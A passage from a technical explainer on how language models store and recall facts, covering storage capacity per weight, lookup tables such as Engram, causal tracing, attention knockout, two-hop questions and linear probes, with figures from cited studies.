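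The reversal curse affects facts stored in the weights. If the statement is in the prompt, models can answer questions about it in either direction, because attention can find the title and draw on the name beside it.

Later work found that changing the training text helps more than changing the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a follow-up about using stored knowledge, tested whether models trained on the biographies could name a person from their attributes. They almost never could unless the training text put the attributes before the name. In 2024, Golovneva and colleagues reduced the problem by training on each text forwards and in reverse, keeping names intact.

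Updated facts leave a similar gap. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts and then replaced the answers in the training sentences. The models began giving the new answer, but when asked whether each answer was correct, they accepted both the old and the new. The new sentences did not state that the old answer was wrong.

### Rare facts

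Forgetting between appearances is a particular problem for rare facts. If the model loses everything it gained from one appearance before the next, the gains never add up, however long training lasts. The learnability threshold, as Chang and colleagues call it, is the longest interval between appearances that still allows learning. It remains a hypothesis because they base it on extending the fitted forgetting line to zero, and they expect it to differ between kinds of fact. Reducing the batch size from 2,048 sequences per update to 128 shortened the estimated time to complete forgetting by a factor of dozens.

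Consistent with this, Kandpal and colleagues reported in 2022 that models trained on real data answer a question more accurately when more training documents mention both its subject and its answer.

A model may also be able to judge whether a proposed answer is right before it can produce the answer itself, as Davidson and colleagues found in their experiments. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. Judging an answer is easier because the question already contains the candidate.

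Davidson and colleagues found the same order in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, using facts from 2002 to 2024. They compared stock prices, which many texts repeat, with basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, which get less coverage. For older events, the models often could not recognise the answer, or could recognise it but not produce it. For more recent events they could increasingly do both, and this change came earlier for the better-covered subjects. The models never fully reached that stage for lottery numbers. Coverage is an estimate because the developers keep their training data secret. The three kinds of fact also differ in ways other than coverage, so comparing years within one subject is cleaner than comparing subjects.

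Low-value training text can also reduce how much useful knowledge a model stores. In one experiment in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), seven-eighths of the training tokens came from "junk" biographies with little worth storing. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the junk cut the useful knowledge stored by a factor of 20. Starting every useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two. A website's name at the top of a page could serve the same purpose, and the model learns on its own which sources are worth storing. Repeating the useful facts more often also helped, but with junk and no special token, the model still stored 1.3 times less after 1,000 appearances per fact than it did after 100 appearances without junk.

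### Bits per weight

The same study measured how much a model can store. With invented people, an experimenter can calculate exactly how much information there is. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. In these biographies, it takes 27.3 bits to pick a full name from the 160 million possible ones, and 47.6 bits to specify a person's attributes. For N people and a model with P weights, the amount stored is approximately

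bits per weight = N ( 27.3 + 47.6 − loss ) / P

where the loss, also in bits, is the average total for a person's name and attributes. Other words in the biography don't count.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models with between 1 million and 500 million weights stored up to about 2 bits per weight. Their depth and width made little difference, and none stored more than 2.3 bits per weight. When each fact appeared 100 times, the models stored at most about 1 bit per weight.

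At 2 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could store 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes, which is an eighth of the memory the weights take up. That would be enough to store the attributes of more than 300 million of these people, not including their names.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained models on strings of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no pattern could help predict it. They measured memorisation by how much the trained model shortens the description of a string:

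bits memorised = 704 + log₂ p( string )

An untrained model that treats all tokens as equally likely assigns the string a probability of 2⁻⁷⁰⁴ and scores zero, while a model that assigns it a probability of 1 scores 704 bits. As Morris and colleagues added strings, the total score rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million weights, the limit was about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings.

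| What the model stores | Bits per weight | For 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, 1,000 appearances per fact | 2 | 2 GB |
| The same, with weights then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 0.7 GB |
| Biographies, 100 appearances per fact | 1 | 1 GB |
| Random strings, trained until storage levels off | 3.6 | 3.6 GB |

The last column assumes that the ratios hold for models much larger than the ones in these experiments.

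The 3.6-bit estimate from Morris and colleagues counts any information about the exact training strings, and their models had nothing else to learn. The 2-bit estimate from Allen-Zhu and Li counts only names and attributes, although the model must also learn the sentences around them. A model trained on varied biographies can also use those facts to answer questions. The 2-bit figure is therefore the better guide to factual knowledge, and the 3.6-bit figure to total storage.

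Neither shows how much a commercial model has actually stored, because few facts appear 1,000 times in clean text. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-weight model could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. Their estimate relies on their belief that those 20.5 billion words contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or under 0.7 bits per word. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that storing every fact in the database Wikidata would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes over the data. The two estimates don't directly conflict, because they cover different sets of facts and assume different amounts of repetition.

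Allen-Zhu and Li also found that models without feed-forward layers still stored nearly 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, so attention matrices can store facts too. When each fact appeared only 100 times, removing the feed-forward layers cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. Feed-forward layers may matter partly because they learn facts faster.

### A separate table for stored patterns

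Some designs give a model a large table from which it reads only a few entries at a time. In January 2026, Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University introduced one called Engram in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. They argue that ordinary transformers waste several early layers on recognising common names and phrases, which a model could look up directly in a table.

At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three. At "le" in the running example, the three would be "Space", "Need" and "le". It first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters. Hash functions, which turn a sequence of tokens into a row number, then select rows from the tables. Different phrases can get the same row number, so Engram uses eight hash functions for each length and joins the selected rows into one vector e.

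This vector is the same wherever the phrase occurs. To check whether it suits the context, the model compares it with the current residual stream h:

g = sigmoid( h · (W_K e) / √d )

The gate g lies between zero and one, and d is the length of h. The model rescales h and W_K e before computing the gate, then multiplies W_V e by the gate. A small further step mixes in nearby positions, and the model adds the result to the stream. If the retrieved vector doesn't fit the context, the gate can block most of it.

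The row numbers depend only on the text, so software can fetch the rows before the network needs them. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion weights in ordinary computer memory, outside the graphics processor, and generation slowed by at most 2.8%.

Engram was compared with a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, in each layer and uses only a few of them for each token. Both models had 26.7 billion weights and used 3.8 billion per token. The Engram model had fewer experts and put 5.7 billion of its weights into the table.

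| Test | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| Questions including many obscure subjects (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| Finding several items in a long text | 84.2 | 97.0 |
| Following variables through a long text | 77.0 | 87.2 |

The small gains on trivia suggest that the table mostly stored what the experts would otherwise have stored. Recall of rare facts barely improved, and a table doesn't change how often they appear in training. Moving too many weights out of the experts made the model worse. The best split gave the table 20% to 25% of the weights that the model doesn't use for a given token.

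When Cheng and colleagues switched off the table in the trained model, the model kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score but 93% of its score on a reading test that supplies the relevant text. They conclude that the table is the main store of factual knowledge. But switching it off would cause a similar drop in the TriviaQA score if the table instead identified the subject of a question and so helped the model retrieve facts stored elsewhere. The test is also harsher because the model had never trained without the table.

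For the long-text tests, which used up to 32,768 tokens, the researchers chose an Engram checkpoint with the same training loss as the comparison model, so its gains on them can't simply reflect better overall prediction. Engram showed no gain in finding a single item, where the comparison model already scored 100%.

Cheng and colleagues explain the gains by how attention and feed-forward layers divide the work. To recognise "Space Needle", attention has to combine information from the earlier tokens at the final token, "le", and feed-forward layers have to respond to the combination. In an example they cite, a model needs about six layers to get from "Wales" to Diana, Princess of Wales. A table near the start of the network can replace much of this work, so attention can draw on more distant text.

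The table also seems to let the network reach later stages of processing in earlier layers. Activations at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the comparison model. That would leave more layers for the rest of the task, which could improve the long-text scores even if attention heads drew on distant tokens no more than before. Measuring where the heads attend in both models would help separate these explanations.

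## How a stored fact is recalled

When a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", it makes the prediction at "of", five tokens after "le", the last token of "Needle". The weights could supply the answer at "le", at "of" or partly at both, and attention has to carry information from "le" to "of".

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to find the activations that matter most for recalling a fact. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. The method runs the same prompt three times.

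1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and a program saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise is three times as large as the normal spread of the embeddings, so the model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
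3. In the restored run, the program adds the same noise, but at one token position and one layer it puts back the vector it saved from the clean run. The rest of the computation continues from there without further interference.

Two differences summarise the result:

total effect = p_clean( Seattle ) − p_corrupted( Seattle )

indirect effect = p_restored( Seattle ) − p_corrupted( Seattle )

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.60 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.35 in the restored run. The total effect is 0.50 and the indirect effect is 0.25, so restoring one vector recovered half of the probability lost to the noise.

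Meng and colleagues did this for every position and layer and averaged the results over 1,000 facts. The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. Vectors at the last token of the prompt also had large effects in the final layers, which is unsurprising because the model computes its prediction from that token's final vector.

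A vector at layer 15 contains everything earlier layers added to it, so this result doesn't show which part of the network produced the useful information. When Meng and colleagues restored only feed-forward outputs at the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 points for attention outputs at the same token. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

They also checked whether the feed-forward layers have to process the subject for recall to work. They restored the clean vector at a given layer but held the feed-forward outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. The low-layer vectors evidently help only if higher feed-forward layers can process them. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead did not produce this pattern.

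Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall a subject's properties at the last token of its name, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. This is the key-value account with the subject as the key. Their figures are averages over many facts, so they don't show which layer holds any one fact. Whether the traced layer is the best place to edit a fact is a separate question.

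### Subject, relation, answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the information from the subject to the prediction. They used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion weights, and about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). They describe recall in three steps:

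1. Early feed-forward layers add many of the subject's attributes to the vector at the last token of its name.
2. Attention carries information about the relation, such as "is owned by", to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in higher layers use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector.

Much of the evidence comes from attention knockout. The researchers set chosen attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the corresponding attention weights zero. This can, for instance, stop the last token from attending to the subject while the rest of the model runs as usual. They blocked attention in several neighbouring layers at a time (nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J), because information blocked in one layer can often get through in the next.

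Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last token earlier than information about the subject. The order was the same when the relation came before the subject in the prompt.

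To see what the subject's vector contains, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the unembedding matrix and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "suit" and "Stark". They counted how many of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. In GPT-2 XL, the share was 4.1% for the average of the name's embeddings and rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at the subject's position cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention in the same layers cut it by less than 30%. The measure is loose, since a word can appear in an article about a subject without stating a fact about it, but the difference between the two interventions is large.

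For the third step, the researchers interpreted the attention output at the last token in the same way. The model's final answer was the top token in at least one layer's attention output for 68.2% of the prompts, and in at least one layer's feed-forward output for 31.3%. When the answer was extracted, it ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads don't simply pass along that vector's top-ranked token.

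Some of these heads also seem to store facts. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, a head's weights linked a token of the subject's name directly to the answer. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models without feed-forward layers can still store facts, so the division of labour in the three steps isn't strict.

### Contributions that add up

In the three-step account, the relation determines which attribute the heads extract. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that much of this selection happens in a simpler way. They studied Pythia 2.8B, an open model, with prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of".

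Because the residual stream is a sum, so is each token's score, apart from a rescaling. If u is the token's vector in the unembedding matrix, then

score(token) = Σ over components c ( output of c · u )

Each attention head's output is in turn a weighted sum over earlier positions. Chughtai and colleagues used this to calculate how much a head raises "Italy" by drawing on "Colosseum" and how much by drawing on "country of". They found four kinds of contribution at the last token:

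- Subject heads draw on the subject and raise its attributes, whether or not the prompt asks for them. One such head raises "basketball" even for "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- Relation heads draw on the relation and raise many possible answers, such as a range of countries, with little regard to the subject.
- Mixed heads draw on both.
- Feed-forward layers mostly raise many possible answers to the relation, without favouring the right one.

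The right answer wins because it is the only token that gets support from both the subject and the relation. With invented numbers, the scores might look like this:

| Source of the contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject ("Colosseum") | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation ("country of") | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A softmax over the three sums gives "Italy" a probability of 79%, even though neither row identifies the answer by itself. Because the softmax exaggerates differences in score, the model can raise the scores of some wrong answers along the way with little harm to its prediction.

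This also explains why the wrong answers ranked just below the right one tend to be other facts about the subject or other answers to the same kind of question. The evidence is narrower than that of Geva and colleagues, though, because the dataset was small and hand-written and contained only facts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens. Chughtai and colleagues saw similar mechanisms in a few other models, but in larger ones the relation heads seemed to depend more on the subject.

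### Athletes and their sports

Both accounts start from a subject vector that already contains the subject's attributes. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind tried to work out exactly how early layers put them there. The team chose a narrow task, naming the sport of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. It used Pythia 2.8B and kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

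Athletes are a good test because the model usually has to combine the tokens of a name to recall the sport. Many people are called "Michael" or "Jordan", so neither name alone determines a sport. The team replaced parts of the network with simpler ones, checked each time how often the result still picked the right sport, and ended up with three stages.

In the first two layers, attention combines the tokens of the name at its last token. For two-token names, this is close to adding a vector for the first name to a vector for the last name. The feed-forward parts of the next five layers then turn the combined vector into one from which a linear map can extract the sport. Finally, attention heads copy the sport to the end of the prompt. One head in layer 16 does so much of this copying that replacing everything from that layer onwards with a linear map built from the head's weights reduced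 accuracy only from 100% to 98%.

The lookup barely depends on the rest of the prompt. The team could extract the sport fairly accurately when the model had processed only the athlete's name. When the team also removed attention after the first two layers, accuracy was 85% with five feed-forward layers and up to 94% with more. Guessing among three equally common sports would be right 33% of the time.

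The team mostly failed to explain how the neurons in those five layers get from "Michael" and "Jordan" to basketball. It couldn't trace this lookup to particular neurons or to a single layer. Cutting the connections between the layers broke the lookup, so they weren't simply doing the same job in parallel. The team recommended treating these layers as a table that turns names into useful vectors, and studying what later layers do with the vectors.

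There may be little more to find. No rule links someone's name to their sport, so a network that has memorised 1,500 arbitrary pairs doesn't need intermediate steps that a person would recognise. If it also stores the pairs in superposition, each neuron takes part in many unrelated lookups. That would explain why the team could describe the table's inputs and outputs, but not how it works inside.

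### Skipped layers and backup routes

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested which layers Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B need to recall a given fact, using 2,000 facts for each model.

One of their examples is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first looked for the earliest layer at which the vectors for "Angela Merkel" are good enough for the model to answer "German". They tested each layer by freezing the vectors after it, so that all later layers received the same ones, and checking whether the model still gave that answer. On average, the vectors were good enough after layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

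They then looked for layers that the vectors for the name could skip. They gave a skipped layer the activations for a different person, such as Bill Gates, and passed the vectors for Merkel straight to the next layer on the path. If the answer was still "German", the skipped layer was unnecessary. Starting from the embeddings, they took the longest jump that worked, then the next longest, until the vectors were good enough.

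| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps on the shortest path found, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average steps on the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Average layer where the alternative path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

Hochman and colleagues found the alternative paths by letting the search continue into deeper layers. These paths could act as backups if something disrupted the usual one, but it isn't clear that the model ever uses them in a normal run. Their depth depends on the method. When the researchers gave the skipped layers a copy of Merkel's own earlier vector instead of one for Bill Gates, Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 17.7 on average.

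The results agree with the first step Geva and colleagues describe, since the subject's vector is ready fairly early. They count against the idea that a fact sits in one layer, because almost every path needed several. They also complicate the idea that the model collects everything in one final vector. When Llama had only the last vector on the path, and the earlier ones came from another person, it failed on 44.5% of the facts, so later tokens evidently draw on the name at several stages of its processing.

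The frozen vector might be good enough because it already contains "German", or it might only identify Merkel clearly enough for layers at the end of the prompt to look up the language. The model would answer correctly in both cases, so freezing the vector can't distinguish between them.

### Differences between models

Most of the early evidence came from GPT-2 and GPT-J. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models from four families, using 100 facts that each model answered correctly.

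In most GPT and Llama models, restoring the outputs of early feed-forward layers at the last subject token had the largest effect, as Meng and colleagues had found. In Qwen 2.5, and in DeepSeek models built on it, restoring the outputs of early attention layers also had a large effect, concentrated in a few layers. Choe and colleagues concluded that Qwen models store facts more in attention than in feed-forward layers.

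Another of their tests points the other way. They restored a clean vector but held the most important attention or feed-forward layer at its corrupted value, and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared:

| Model | Attention layer held | Feed-forward layer held |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

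On this test, feed-forward layers matter far more than attention layers in all four models. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention, because information blocked at one attention layer can take another route. So they switched off five neighbouring layers at a time and counted how many of the model's top tokens were related to the subject. Switching off early attention greatly reduced this count in the Qwen models, but also in Llama 3.2 3B, so the difference doesn't follow model families exactly.

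A drop of this kind doesn't show that attention stores the facts. In the athlete study, attention in the first two layers joined the parts of a name, and feed-forward layers then looked up the sport. Switching off that attention would also ruin the answer, because the feed-forward layers would no longer receive the full name. Qwen models may still keep most facts in feed-forward weights but depend more on early attention to assemble names, or do that work in fewer layers.

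### Two routes for newly learned facts

Patching can mislead researchers about where recall happens. Replacing a vector removes everything earlier layers have written to it, so a component may appear important just because it passes information along. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) exchanged weights instead of activations in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*.

They fine-tuned four models on facts about films and their stars. In the main experiment, the actors were real and the films were invented. They then ran the original model on a prompt that names one actor and asks for the co-star, but used the fine-tuned weights at selected token positions. Any new fact in the answer must come from the weights at those positions. They counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five tokens.

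Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Using them everywhere except those two places gave accuracy close to zero. This shows that the model can recall the co-star in two ways. It can add the co-star to the actor's vector while processing the name, as Geva and colleagues describe, or it can look up the co-star at the last token, from a name vector that contains nothing about the new film.

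In some models and sentences, one route was enough to recall the fact. The lookup at the last token was much stronger in Gemma 1.1 and Llama 3 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, while GPT-2 XL seemed to have the strongest route through the name. The three-step account may therefore best fit the models it was developed on. The stronger lookup at the last token also makes the second reading of the freezing test more plausible for Llama, since a vector that only identifies Merkel could be enough if the model can look up the fact there.

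Nief and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible for the lookup at the last token. They used the reversal curse to separate learning the fact from learning the format of the task. One model was trained on each pair of actors in only one order, so it learned the format but couldn't answer the reverse question. Another was trained on both orders. At the last token, the researchers replaced weights in the first model with weights from the second. In the last quarter of the layers of Gemma and Llama, replacing the feed-forward weights and the matrices that map attention results back to the residual stream restored most of the missing accuracy.

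Fine-tuning a model on a thousand facts in a few sentence patterns is very different from training it on trillions of tokens, so the model may not use the same two routes to recall facts from its original training. In a more realistic test, Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on Wikipedia articles about 20 films released after the model. Together, the same two positions again restored nearly all the accuracy, but each was weaker alone.

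### Questions that need two facts

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call Texas the bridge entity. A model can often answer "Austin" without writing "Texas" first.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied this prompt in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found activations that represent Texas, and when they replaced these with ones that represent California, the model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step therefore affected the answer. The researchers also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin working alongside it.

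In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied many such questions in six Llama and Pythia models. One example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They removed questions that a model could still answer when part of the prompt was missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is", because those don't require two steps.

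To find out when each step happens, researchers took a vector from the run and inserted it into a separate prompt that makes the model describe whatever the vector represents. Using vectors from the position of the first entity ("Imagine"), the model could describe the bridge entity (John Lennon) in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly with vectors from early layers. The answer (Yoko Ono) appeared later, at the last token of the original prompt. For questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average and the answer at layer 13.5.

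This order creates a problem because each layer has its own weights. Suppose the layers that can get from Texas to Austin are near the start of the network. When "Texas" is in the prompt, its vector passes through all of them. But when the model has to work out Texas from Dallas, Texas may appear only after some of those layers have run, and the network can't run them again.

The failures partly fit this explanation. Biran and colleagues looked at questions where a model knew both facts separately but couldn't combine them. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge appeared at layer 11.9 on average for these questions, three layers later than when the model succeeded. But the difference was small in some models, and in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

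In a more direct test, Biran and colleagues saved a vector from a later layer, ran the prompt again and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. This "back-patching" corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. In those cases the model had stored the necessary knowledge, and a different path through the layers was enough to use it. The figures are upper limits, because the researchers counted a success if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs. The researchers don't present back-patching as a practical way to improve a model.

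The model can avoid this problem by writing out the intermediate answer. Once "Texas" is in the text, it passes through every layer, starting with the first, as it would in a one-step question.

Whether a model can combine facts also depends on how it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, so that the models couldn't have seen the combined answer before. They couldn't combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one. One possible reason is that the original training repeats real facts in many contexts, which makes them usable from more layers, while fine-tuning may store a new fact only in the layers used to answer one-step questions.

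Real facts make it harder to tell whether a model has taken both steps. It may have learned from its training text that "Dallas" and "Austin" often occur together, and so guess the capital without using Texas. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*).

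Newer models are moderately good at two-hop questions. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested several of them on a new set of questions about real facts. One question was which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
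|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

Claude Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so this ability doesn't improve with every release. Companies have released stronger models since January, and the best of them may score higher. Still, Gemini 3 Pro missed two-fifths of the two-hop questions, even though models generally know the facts involved.

### Recognising a known name

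A prompt can also contain a name the model has no facts about. The network still computes a vector for the name, and the softmax always ranks some token first, so the model always produces some output. If the prompt asks for a sport, the relation heads and feed-forward layers make the names of sports more likely whoever the person is, so the model will guess one unless something else prevents it.

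The Anthropic researchers found such a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They compared a question about Michael Jordan's sport with the same question about "Michael Batkin", an invented name. When a user asks a question, a group of features (patterns of activity that the researchers could interpret) is active by default and leads the model to say it doesn't know. Other features respond to familiar names and suppress the first group, which allows the model to answer. When the researchers activated the familiar-name features during the question about Batkin, the model said he played chess instead of declining to answer.

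This suggests that some false answers arise because the model can recognise a name without having stored the fact the user wants, and recognition alone may be enough to stop it from declining to answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known paper he didn't write. The entity neurons in Qwen2.5-7B also suggest that recognising a subject and recalling a fact about it are separate steps. The Anthropic evidence comes from a few prompts in one model, and the researchers identified the features using a simplified copy of the network that only approximates its behaviour. The strongest part of this evidence is the intervention on Batkin, because it changed the model's own answer.

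## What probes of activations show

If the network has added facts about the Space Needle to the vector at "le", researchers should be able to read them from that vector before the model answers. They do this by training probes on the activations. Much of the evidence about where facts appear in a network comes from probes, but a successful probe is easy to misinterpret.

### Training and scoring a probe

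Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's vector for a city contains the city's country. *RAVEL* (2024), a dataset suited to this question, covers cities in 158 countries and also lists each city's continent, language and time zone. The researcher runs Llama 3.1 8B on each name and saves the vector h at the name's last token, from one chosen layer. Earlier tokens won't do, because the mask stops them from using the whole name. A linear probe then gives each country a probability:

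p( country | h ) = softmax( A h + b )

The matrix A has a row of 4,096 numbers for each country, about 650,000 numbers in all, and b has one number per country. Training adjusts A and b to lower −log p(correct country) and does not change the language model's weights.

Researchers test the probe on cities held out of training and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common country. If a probe trained on Lyon and Marseille gets Toulouse right, it can't have memorised the answer, so the vectors for French cities must have something in common. French place names tend to look French, though, so the probe may be recognising spelling rather than a stored fact. Training a second probe on the input embeddings of the same names shows how accurately the country can be predicted from the tokens alone.

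### One linear map for a whole relation

The country probe can only choose among countries it saw in training. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested something more general, a single map that turns any subject's vector into the output vector for its answer:

o ≈ β W s + b

Here, s is the vector at the subject's last token in a chosen layer, and o is the final vector from which the model predicts the answer. Hernandez and colleagues found W without training, by calculating how small changes in s would change o in the model and averaging the results over eight examples. This underestimated the size of the changes in o, so they multiplied W by a constant β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J.

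They tested 47 relations, using only facts that GPT-J got right, and counted the map as successful when its top token matched the model's. For 48% of the relations, the map succeeded for most subjects.

| Relation | Subjects for which the map matched GPT-J |
|---|---|
| Adjective and its superlative | 93% |
| Country and its capital | 84% |
| Athlete and sport | 78% |
| Person and occupation | 41% |
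| Company and its chief executive | 6% at most |

Results were worst for relations whose answers are names of people or companies. GPT-J could name the chief executives of dozens of companies, so it had stored those facts, but no linear map from a single layer recovered them. A failed linear probe therefore doesn't show that the information is missing.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same spread in a newer model, OLMo 3 7B. The linear map matched the model's answer for 87.5% of capitals and 7.5% of people's fathers. They could largely predict which relations would work without using the relation itself. To do this, they estimated which words the model was likely to produce after each subject's name and "is known for", then checked how highly the model's answer to the real question ranked among them.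 Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with the map's success at 0.74. The map seems to work best when the answer is already one of the subject's prominent associations.

They also tested what each part of the maps contributes, using 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. The map for capitals gave the correct capital for 12 of them. When they kept its constant b but took the part that depends on the country from the map for largest cities, they still got 12 correct capitals. The constant alone gave none. So the country's vector supplies its associations, the constant supplies the relation, and adding them produces the answer, much as Chughtai and colleagues found for attention heads.

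Rohweder and colleagues point out a weakness in the scoring, which uses only the first token of an answer. When asked which university someone attended, the model produced "University" as its first token for 54 of 91 people. A map that ignored the person and always produced "University" would match the model 59% of the time.

### Estimating knowledge before the model answers

A probe can also estimate how much a model knows about a subject overall. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, collected about five questions on each of 3,472 subjects and measured the share that a model answered correctly. They then trained a probe to predict that share from the subject's name alone:

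predicted accuracy = sigmoid( θ · z )

The vector z is an average of the activations at the name's last token in three layers, about three-quarters of the way through the network. On new subjects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the model's actual accuracy, depending on the model. The number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.32. In two models, a similar probe predicted how accurate a biography written by the model would be, with correlations of up to 0.77.

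A correlation of 0.68 accounts for a little under half of the variation between subjects, and the probe doesn't show which facts are missing. Some of its success may come from detecting the kind of subject. Tokens such as "Movie" and "Senator" raised the predicted score, and the models' knowledge of films and politicians was in fact above average.

Gottesman and Geva also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on text about one subject at a time and checked how this affected its knowledge of other subjects. They selected 85 subjects for which accuracy had fallen, from 50% to 24% on average, while the probe's estimate had barely changed. To test whether the probe was wrong, they copied the subject's vectors from a middle layer of the fine-tuned model into its second-to-last layer, skipping most of the layers between. Accuracy returned to within a percentage point of its original level on average. The facts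 were still in the vectors, but the later layers had prevented the model from outputting them.

Other probes target the relation instead of the subject. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) had models fill in two names blanked out of a sentence. Just before the model wrote the second name, a probe had to identify how the two were related, such as parent and child. The probe chose among five relations, given five examples of each.

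In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe that used the separate contributions of individual attention heads was right 91.1% of the time, compared with 86.8% for one that used the combined attention output. Adding the heads together evidently makes some of the information harder to recover. With 16 relations to choose from, the best model's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 72%. It ranged from 99% for the constellation a star belongs to down to 40% for "part of". Relations with many possible answers were harder, as Hernandez and colleagues also found.

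The blanked-out sentence usually expresses the relation, so this probe could succeed without any stored fact about the two people. Popovič and Färber also calculated which heads and words each of the probe's decisions depended on, but they note that this explains those decisions and not the model's computation.

### Right answers the model doesn't give

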